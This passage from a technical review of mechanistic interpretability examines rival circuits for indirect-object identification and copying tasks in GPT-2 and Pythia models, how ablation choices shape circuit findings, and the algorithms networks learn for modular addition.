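Fruitfulness does favour {h₃, h₄}, which predicts the network's answers on intermediate inputs much better. It is also the only virtue that requires new experiments to assess.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently and that the field has not agreed on one. They report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of by the number of active features ensures a unique explanation in terms of features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model with two minimal explanations that are exchanged by a symmetry of the model, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rate them equally and cannot decide between them.

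## Different circuits for the same task in one language model

The hand-built XOR network contains two perfect circuits with no units in common. GPT-2 small is too large for anyone to list all its circuits, but researchers can search for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that found pairs of IOI circuits with very few edges in common, and concludes that a language model can perform one task through several distinct mechanisms. A month later, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with the first paper, reported 75 different circuits and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

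### Penalising reused edges

The search builds on DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP can learn which of a model's weights and which of its edges to keep, but this search applies it only to edges. Each edge e has an adjustable score l_e, and the function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the edge is likely to stay. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce

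loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

The fidelity term is large if the circuit gives the model's answer a low probability. The sparsity term grows with the number of edges, and the completeness term is large if the rest of the model does better than guessing. The fourth term is the new one. If R is the set of edges in an earlier circuit and |E| is the number of edges in the whole model, then

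overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

The search therefore penalizes reused edges, which favors circuits made of different ones. To test the resulting circuit, the researchers set every edge outside it to zero and check whether the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
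| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. A and B differ mainly in how they connect nodes. Each uses about 70% of the model's nodes, and their overlap in nodes is 64.2%.

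The researchers then repeated the search until they had 20 IOI circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one circuit, only 11 appear in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

The 11 edges could also be a small common core that remained in every circuit despite a penalty on reusing edges. Adding a circuit to the collection can remove edges from the shared set but never add any. The set reached 11 edges with the sixteenth circuit and stayed there through the twentieth. If the circuits were random sets of the same size, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20. With only these 11 edges, the model still answers more than 90% of the prompts correctly.

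Wang and colleagues' toy model had two interchangeable circuits and kept working when one was removed. But removing circuit A from GPT-2 small drops accuracy to chance (last row of the table), even though it takes away only 7% of B's edges. Either B depends on the edges it shares with A, or B does the task only when the rest of the model is switched off. In both cases, A and B are not two independent mechanisms that both work in the intact model. The researchers distinguish their circuits from backup heads because, they say, the circuits are already active in normal operation, but measuring a circuit's accuracy in isolation cannot establish that.

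### What the theorem assumes

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also includes a theorem meant to explain why rival circuits arise. Let J_e(x) be the amount that edge e contributes to the logits on prompt x. The theorem takes these contributions to be additive and considers two sets of edges, A and B, that have little overlap and satisfy

|Σ_{e in A} J_e(x) − Σ_{e in B} J_e(x)| ≤ δ

for every logit and every prompt. If the model's preferred token always leads by a margin of more than 2δ, both circuits give the model's answer. The reasoning about the margin is sound. If no logit moves by more than δ from its value in the model, the leader's advantage shrinks by at most 2δ and remains positive.

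But the theorem starts from two dissimilar sets with matching contributions, and whether such sets exist is the question. The proof tries to supply them with a pigeonhole argument: if there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must have nearly the same output. Suppose each circuit keeps s of E edges, no edge contributes more than B to any logit, and D is the number of logits to match, counted over all prompts. Dividing the range of each logit into steps of width δ gives at most

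K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells. If the number of possible circuits exceeds K, two of them fall into the same cell.

For GPT-2 small, this formula guarantees little. The proof uses one edge for each head and each MLP. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so E is 12 × 13 = 156, and there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. K is at least 2^D, so the guarantee is lost once D reaches 156. If only the logits of the two names have to match, this happens at 78 prompts. If the logits of all roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary have to match, one prompt is enough, even with E set to the roughly 32,500 edges used in the experiments. Guaranteeing that the two circuits are also dissimilar requires many more circuits per cell. Such pairs may exist even where this argument does not prove it.

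Two circuits in the same cell also match each other but not necessarily the model: both could favour "John" by the same amount even if the model does not. The proof deals with this by assuming that a circuit's logits stay within δ of the model's, which amounts to assuming that the circuit is faithful.

The additivity is also questionable. It is a local approximation around the intact model and leaves out the layer norms, but the experiments remove about 97% of the model's edges. The case for alternative circuits therefore depends on the search results, and the theorem adds little.

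### Three edges through head 10.7

The researchers searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that still did the task, and found a chain of three:

input → first MLP → values of head 10.7 → output

The model answers 86.7% of the IOI prompts correctly when every edge outside this chain is set to zero. This is surprising because, in the published circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the correct name.

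The following explanation is an inference from the three edges and earlier work on this head, and the paper does not report it as a result.

1. Nothing in the circuit feeds the head's queries or keys, so they are the same at every position. The softmax then gives each of the n tokens in the sentence the same weight, 1/n.
2. The head writes the average of what it would write for each token separately. Since it performs copy suppression, reading a name lowers that name's logit.
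3. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers "John" more.

If full attention to "John" would lower its logit by s_J, and full attention to "Mary" would lower hers by s_M, then

logit difference = (2s_J − s_M)/n

In a sentence of 14 tokens with both strengths equal to 7, "John" loses 1 and "Mary" loses 0.5, so "Mary" ends up 0.5 ahead. The answer is wrong only if the head suppresses the correct name more than twice as strongly as the repeated one. Such cases might account for some of the 13.3% of errors. McDougall and colleagues' weight analysis makes the second step plausible, because it used token vectors taken after the first MLP and found that, for most of the vocabulary, the head suppresses the token it reads.

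On this account, the three-edge circuit finds the right name by crudely counting repetitions. The published circuit detects the repeated name, passes its position to the end of the sentence and copies the other name. The three-edge circuit does none of this. It lowers the scores of both names, including "Mary", so it would probably rank many words that are not in the sentence above either of them. It passes only because the test compares two names. The account could be tested on sentences that mention each name twice, where the circuit should have no consistent preference for the right one.

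In normal use, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" instead of spreading its attention evenly. Setting its other inputs to zero puts it in a state it would not otherwise enter, in which it happens to favour the right answer. The circuit therefore shows what these parts can do, which may differ from what they do in the intact model.

#### Are the three edges necessary?

The edges in this chain seem to be necessary for the full IOI task. Removing them from the circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. All 20 circuits contain this chain, so the circuits may differ mostly in the edges that raise accuracy from 86.7% to nearly 100%.

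The researchers nevertheless argue that the chain is not essential. They split the task by the order of the names and, for each half, found sparse circuits that worked without the three edges. However, the split may make the task easier, because if the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can output that name without detecting that the other one is repeated. Two such circuits would not be an alternative way to do the whole task.

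They also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These figures are hard to reconcile. The edges form a chain, so removing the last one already stops head 10.7 from affecting the logits directly. Removing the middle one as well can only change what the head passes to later parts of the model, yet accuracy drops from 99.8% to 31.6%. At that accuracy, the model ranks the repeated name above the right one on most prompts. But head 10.7 normally lowers the right name's logit, so removing its contribution should make the right answer more likely. Until someone repeats the measurement, the table is poor evidence that the model can perform the task without any one of the edges.

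### Accuracy as a weak criterion

The main objection to these rival circuits is that the test is too easy. A circuit passes if it ranks one name above another by any margin, regardless of what else it predicts, and there are roughly 32,500 edges to choose from when searching for such a circuit.

Yu and colleagues defend both parts of the test. They regard zero ablation as the strictest way to remove a component, because replacing its output with an average or a value from another prompt can leave in some information about the input. They report that circuits found by patching often drop to near-random accuracy when the removed components are set to zero. They also consider it unfair to compare a circuit with the model over the whole vocabulary, since a circuit for one task need not preserve the model's other abilities.

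The number of different circuits that pass depends heavily on the choice of criterion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, with two objectives. One rewards the right answer, and the other rewards matching the model's full output distribution.

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
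| IOI | Right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | Right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

They conclude that matching the full distribution only makes the method look stable, because it forces every circuit to keep edges unrelated to the task. An equally possible explanation is that rewarding only the right answer lets in circuits the model does not normally use, such as the one that counts repetitions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. But even under the stricter objective, the two least similar runs share only about a third of their edges, so a stricter test reduces the number of competing circuits but still leaves more than one.

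ACDC, which tests edges one by one, also finds different circuits for the same task, depending on the arbitrary order in which it examines the heads within a layer. With replacement values from other prompts, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 (about half) were common to all runs. With zeros as replacement values, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 (about a seventh) were common to all runs.

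A useful control would be to run the same search for a circuit that prefers the repeated name. If the search found one with 100% accuracy, the success of A and B would be evidence more of the search's flexibility than of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a task that always requires the same computation. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five words again, and has to continue with the target. Induction heads can do this. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a fifth condition that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

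Taken at face value, the circuits suggest that models process rare and common words differently. Two circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than two from different bands, and in all but the smallest model the circuits for rarer words are larger. To see whether this matters, the researchers took the edges found in all five conditions as a core and added the edges found only in one band. They then measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

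transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value near 1 means that the supposedly specialised edges help everywhere.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
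| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, adding one band's own edges raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that the structural differences between the circuits do not correspond to different functions.

The edges common to all five conditions can't match the full circuits' accuracy by themselves, and in the largest model they reach only 14% of it. Including every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap in all models except the smallest. ACDC seems to choose among edges that can replace one another, so requiring an edge to appear in every condition discards too many. This is also a reason not to read too much into the small number of edges shared by all 20 IOI circuits.

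Whole circuits transfer less evenly than the added edges do. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges. Edges also have a small but statistically reliable advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. This advantage disappears under zero ablation, but in the three largest models zero ablation leaves almost no gain to compare.

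In a further test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output then matched that prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and replacements within a band worked no better. This is limited evidence that the bands share a circuit, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer is largely determined. The swaps show that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but two different computations could produce the same representation.

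#### Could the tests have found a real difference?

The circuits might appear interchangeable only because the method cannot detect separate mechanisms. To test this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while after the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a fixed table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the routes were separate.

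The same analysis gave a clearly different result on these six models. Circuits for the same route had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different routes had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might still miss a subtler difference in a pretrained model, particularly because ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions together.

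The main result also held for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a distant subject. Transfer efficiencies were 94% to 99% across the three bands matched for word length. The circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger in this task, so the size difference seems specific to copying.

### Scoring whole nodes or single edges

The scores of these circuits also depend on whether the experimenter keeps individual edges or whole nodes active. Suppose the search includes the edge from head a to head b but rejects the edge from a to c. Edge-based scoring keeps only the edge to b, while node-based scoring keeps every edge leaving a, including the one to c.

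In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core (the edges common to all five conditions) has an accuracy of about 12% under edge-based scoring. Node-based scoring, which keeps every outgoing connection from the same nodes, raises this to about 97%. A researcher who used only node-based scoring would conclude that the strict core was nearly sufficient and overlook the missing edges. The increase is smaller in Pythia-70M, at 22 points compared with 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

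The extra connections can lower a circuit's score, as they did for the IOI circuit in Miller and colleagues' tests. Whether they raise or lower the score, a node-based score is for a larger circuit than the one the search returned.

Lists of nodes can also be too coarse to reveal anything specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLPs damages performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits consist largely of the same MLPs. The 64.2% overlap in nodes between IOI circuits A and B is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Circuits of single neurons are more specific to a task, but the neurons that recur across a task's examples make up only a small part of each example's circuit.

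### Many mechanisms or many descriptions

The IOI and copying results are compatible as observations, since both show that a search can return many different sets of edges for one task. They differ in what they imply about the model. The researchers behind *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separate three possible sources of the variety:

- The search is unstable and keeps different edges on each run.
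- Several small subgraphs are equally good at reproducing the behaviour.
- The model itself contains several independent pathways that do the task.

Their data support the first two possibilities and are consistent with the third, but they say that showing the third would require targeted ablation of several circuits. Only the third would justify speaking of many mechanisms.

The available evidence is mostly against GPT-2 small having separate mechanisms for the same task. Removing circuit A breaks the model although most of circuit B remains, and all 20 circuits contain the same path through head 10.7. The three-edge circuit may well work differently from the published one, but probably only because zero ablation has changed how the head attends. The evidence for a single mechanism is stronger on the copying task, because the researchers compared the circuits' behaviour across conditions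 and had a control in which the same comparison failed. Even so, interchangeable circuits could contain parallel routes that are active on every kind of input, and comparing frequency bands would not separate those routes.

Circuits can also fail to transfer between prompts that differ in structure, not just vocabulary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for several variants of the same task, such as IOI with three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested, and in some pairs neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other's prompts. Failure in both directions is better evidence of separate mechanisms than low edge overlap, provided that two circuits found on the same variant do transfer to each other's prompts.

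## Indirect-object identification in other prompts and other models

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI drops any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. It gives no answer if "Mary was happy" is inserted before "John gave a drink to", because both names then occur twice. GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John" on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether the model uses the same heads to do this.

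### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

They generated 200 prompts in which "Mary" occurs twice and 200 in which a further sentence, such as "Mary sat on a bench", adds a third occurrence. The table gives average logit differences for the full model, the published circuit run alone, and a new circuit they found for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | New circuit |
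|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit outperforms the full model on the new prompts, by a factor of 2.6 when "Mary" occurs three times. It should fail on these prompts if it carries out the published algorithm.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the test replaces their outputs at other positions with averages. That removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit can then detect only that the wrong name is repeated, so the test itself reveals the right answer. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.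 They call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject. Ordinary IOI prompts can't expose it because "John" is the only repeated name in them.

Repeating the path patching on the full model with the new prompts showed that the same 26 heads mattered. The new circuits needed the original 110 edges plus only 10 more for each additional "Mary". The extra edges carry the signal that "Mary" is repeated too, which lowers the logit difference and brings the circuit closer to the model. However, the new circuits' logit difference is still more than a fifth below the model's.

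The model therefore uses the same heads on these prompts but not the rule "drop every repeated name", since it must somehow favour one repeated name over the other. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably accounts for much of its success, but Nainani and colleagues did not establish how the model makes this choice. In all their examples the second "John" is also the last name before the blank, so a preference for suppressing the most recent repeated name would be enough. They also found that the model does better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and that previous token head 2.2 responds mainly to whichever name comes first.

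### One circuit for each prompt

Averaging over prompts can hide an effect of name order. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. Its 3,000 prompts combine 15 wordings with two name orders. The correct name comes first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

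Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompt. It uses a standard matrix decomposition to split a head's attention score into separate channels:

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j)

Channel k has a strength σ_k. It compares the direction u_k at the attending position with the direction v_k at the attended position. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to each channel divides into contributions from individual earlier components. The tracing then works backwards:

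1. Find the components that directly affect the right name's logit.
2. For each attention head among them, estimate how much each earlier component contributes to its attention weight through each channel. The estimate allows for competition from other positions in the softmax.
3. Remove the largest contributions one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit.
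4. Repeat from step 2 for the heads that those contributions came from.

Franco and colleagues measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same channel, and grouped similar circuits together. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups, mainly by wording rather than name order. In Gemma 2 2B, they didn't group cleanly by either. Franco and colleagues concluded that none of the three models has a single IOI circuit.

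The groups were much less distinct when compared only by heads and MLPs, or by edges without channels. The prompts thus differ more in what passes between the heads than in which heads take part. Low overlap also doesn't show that two circuits work differently. The copying circuits, for example, varied with word frequency but worked on all the words. In Pythia-160M, some of the differences look minor. Prompts about "commuting to the station" contain an extra "to", and head 4.5 is active at the final "to" in their typical circuit but not in the typical circuit for "working at the store". Most of the other heads receive closely matching signals in both circuits.

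The evidence for a real difference is stronger in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit from each of the two groups and compared the signals that each head receives. Name mover 9.9 appears in both circuits, but the signals that shape its queries point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative), and those that shape its keys are nearly unrelated. When the right name comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 matches the two. When the right name comes first, the labels include only general cues about parallel structure.

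Franco and colleagues interpret this as one head receiving input from two different mechanisms. The published account could explain part of it with a single mechanism. The S-inhibition heads mostly transmit the position of the repeated name, which changes with the name order. If the model encodes "first" and "second" as opposite values along one direction, the signal to the queries would reverse without any change in the algorithm. This explains less well why the signals to the keys are unrelated instead of opposite. Franco and colleagues also compared the signals using only one typical prompt from each group, and they call the labels suggestive, not conclusive.

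In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task grouped first by name order and then by language. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages.

Tracing only correct answers misses another effect of wording. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 93.3% of the prompts about "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. They counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote the right name next. "Gave the keys to" can also continue with "the", so many of these failures may not involve confusing the two names. The logit difference would not detect such failures.

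### Shared roles in larger models

The best evidence that the explanation extends beyond GPT-2 small comes from a larger model, GPT-2 medium. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the path patching in GPT-2 medium and found every kind of head that the published circuit contains. The model preferred the right name on all 1,000 of their prompts.

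The one role that changed in GPT-2 medium was that of the negative heads. The only active one, 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small do this to "Mary". Head 19.1 was the most important head for the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues then studied a task about coloured objects. After one worked example, the prompt lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. As in IOI, early heads detect a repeated word ("pencil") and later heads copy a word from the prompt. Between these steps, the S-inhibition heads in IOI steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, whereas "content gatherer" heads in the colour task steer them towards the object in the question. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for either task, 25 were important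 for both.

GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as the IOI explanation predicted. This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap between the two circuits alone, because the overlap depends on the cutoff for importance.

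Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied IOI throughout the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model's performance on the task stayed steady.

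To check whether the algorithm also stayed the same, they measured each stage separately. They divided the effect of ablating the heads with the expected role by the effect of ablating every head that could have acted at that stage. These ratios changed little during training once the circuit had formed. The ratio for the name movers and copy suppression heads, which act at the final stage, was more than 70%, and the ratios for the earlier stages were generally above 50%.

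Some roles again differed from those in GPT-2 small. The copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models because both names were already strongly predicted, and these heads lowered the prediction of the repeated name more than that of the other name. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though larger ones did. All the models came from one family with the same training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained differently.

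### Three models, three leading head types

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models from different sources, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Xu selected heads only by where they attend. For example, a head counted as a candidate name mover if it attended from the end of the sentence to the right name more than to the wrong one. Xu then mean-ablated each group of candidates and measured the change in accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if the right name had the highest logit of all tokens.

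A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the selected heads have a special role, because removing any five heads from the same layers might lower accuracy by a similar amount. As a matched random-head control, Xu therefore ablated an equal number of randomly chosen other heads from the same layers, using ten random draws, and compared the results. Brackets show the mean and standard deviation for the random heads where Xu reports them. All figures are changes in percentage points.

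| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover pattern | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Xu concludes that the main heads for IOI are previous token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. In Pythia, ablating the heads that look like name movers slightly improves accuracy, though the improvement is only about one standard deviation from the random result.

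The control needs more than one random draw. In OLMo, ablating one random draw of heads raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the S-inhibition heads look infinitely more important than random heads. Over ten draws, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. The control is also weak for heads in the first layers, because all later layers depend on their output. On another task, continuing sequences such as days of the week, ablating five selected heads in OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads in that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

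#### How much weight the comparison can bear

Xu's measure of accuracy depends both on whether the model predicts a name at all and on whether it picks the right one. OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy is only 58.6% because it often ranks some other word above both. An ablation can therefore raise accuracy just by making those other words less likely. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads with the S-inhibition pattern thus matter in all three models, though the comparison of leading head types obscures this.

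The result for Pythia's name movers could instead be due to self-repair, which might have led Xu's procedure to reject the name movers in GPT-2 small too. In Pythia, ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together reduced accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition candidates alone, and changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. The name-mover candidates, which seemed useless when ablated alone, apparently contribute once the S-inhibition candidates are ablated. Self-repair would also reduce the conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who measured direct effects by path patching and found name movers important across the Pythia models.

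GPT-2 small was the obvious model for testing the procedure, because its name movers are known. Xu excluded it on the grounds that it can't do the task, reporting that it prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and Nainani and colleagues found a logit difference of 3.48, close to Wang's. A stricter scoring rule can't explain the discrepancy, because both percentages come from comparing the same two logits. Xu's sentences also follow an ordinary IOI template. An error in scoring or tokenization seems more likely than a failure of the model, particularly because Xu checked that every word was a single token only for the three larger models. The 57% figure does not invalidate the results for those models, but excluding GPT-2 small left the procedure untested on a known circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the companion paper that introduced the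 procedure, describes it as a fast pre-filter to use before slower analyses.

### Attention patterns and causal roles

There is better evidence for Xu's more general warning that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to what it contributes. In one of the other tasks, the prompt gives the home cities of two people and the model has to name one of the cities. Xu selected five heads in Pythia that attend to the correct city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of any text, and they attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one.

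Excluding heads that mainly attend to the first token solved the problem in Pythia, where ablating the next five candidates lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. But in OLMo the same filter removed the heads that mattered. Xu recommends ablating each selected head separately to see whether it helps or hurts, although this can still miss heads that compensate for each other.

Selecting heads by a well-established attention pattern can miss most of a mechanism. In each of several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) selected the five heads that best fit the induction pattern on repeated random text. Ablating them removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's benefit from the repetition.

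Some models may have no small set of name movers. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for them in Gemma-3-4B by patching in heads from prompts with the two people's roles swapped. The strongest head moved the logit difference only 27% of the way to its value on the swapped prompt. Three of the top ten heads had a copy score of zero, so they did not promote the name they attended to. This was a side experiment in a study of another task, and Thavarasa and Sukumar call the comparison suggestive.

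### Which parts carried over

The general algorithm carried over best to other models. Like GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models detect the repeated name, direct attention away from it and copy the other name. The details are less certain, since even GPT-2 small does not simply discard every repeated name.

Most head roles also recur in these two families, but the same role can have opposite effects in different models. The heads that suppress names work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but favor it in GPT-2 medium and Pythia. The experiments on OLMo, OLMoE and Gemma 3 are too limited to show whether the roles are different or just spread over more heads.

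The particular heads are the part of the circuit explanation that generalizes least. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small remained important when the prompts changed, but in Pythia-160M individual heads lost their roles during training while the algorithm stayed the same. A list of heads therefore describes one trained model, and further training can make the list inaccurate.

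## Addition: rival algorithms read from trained networks

Nobody can look up which algorithm GPT-2 small uses for IOI. Careful researchers have also inferred different algorithms from networks trained on the same sums, although arithmetic seems an easier case. Mathematicians understand the task completely, and a network trained only on arithmetic can be small enough to run on every possible input.

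### Adding on a clock

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network only memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get the other pairs right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

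Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The embedding stores the sine and cosine of this angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs as the standard identities require:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

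sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a clock face with k = 1, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which correspond to 30°, or one o'clock. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, so the lead is only 0.13. Adding a second frequency widens the lead. With k = 5, neighbouring hours are 150° apart, so 0 and 2 score −0.87. Across both frequencies, the right answer scores a total of 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.

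The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five score waves explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The logits depend on the MLP's output almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

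### The clock and the pizza

These tests are strong evidence that the network computes the sine and cosine of the sum, but weaker evidence of how it computes them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a different method. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One learned its attention weights as usual, and the other had constant attention, which gave both numbers equal weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles.

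The identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Learned attention can do this, because the attention weights multiply whatever the heads copy. Constant attention can only add the two vectors. Zhong and colleagues therefore proposed that the second network averages the two points on the circle:

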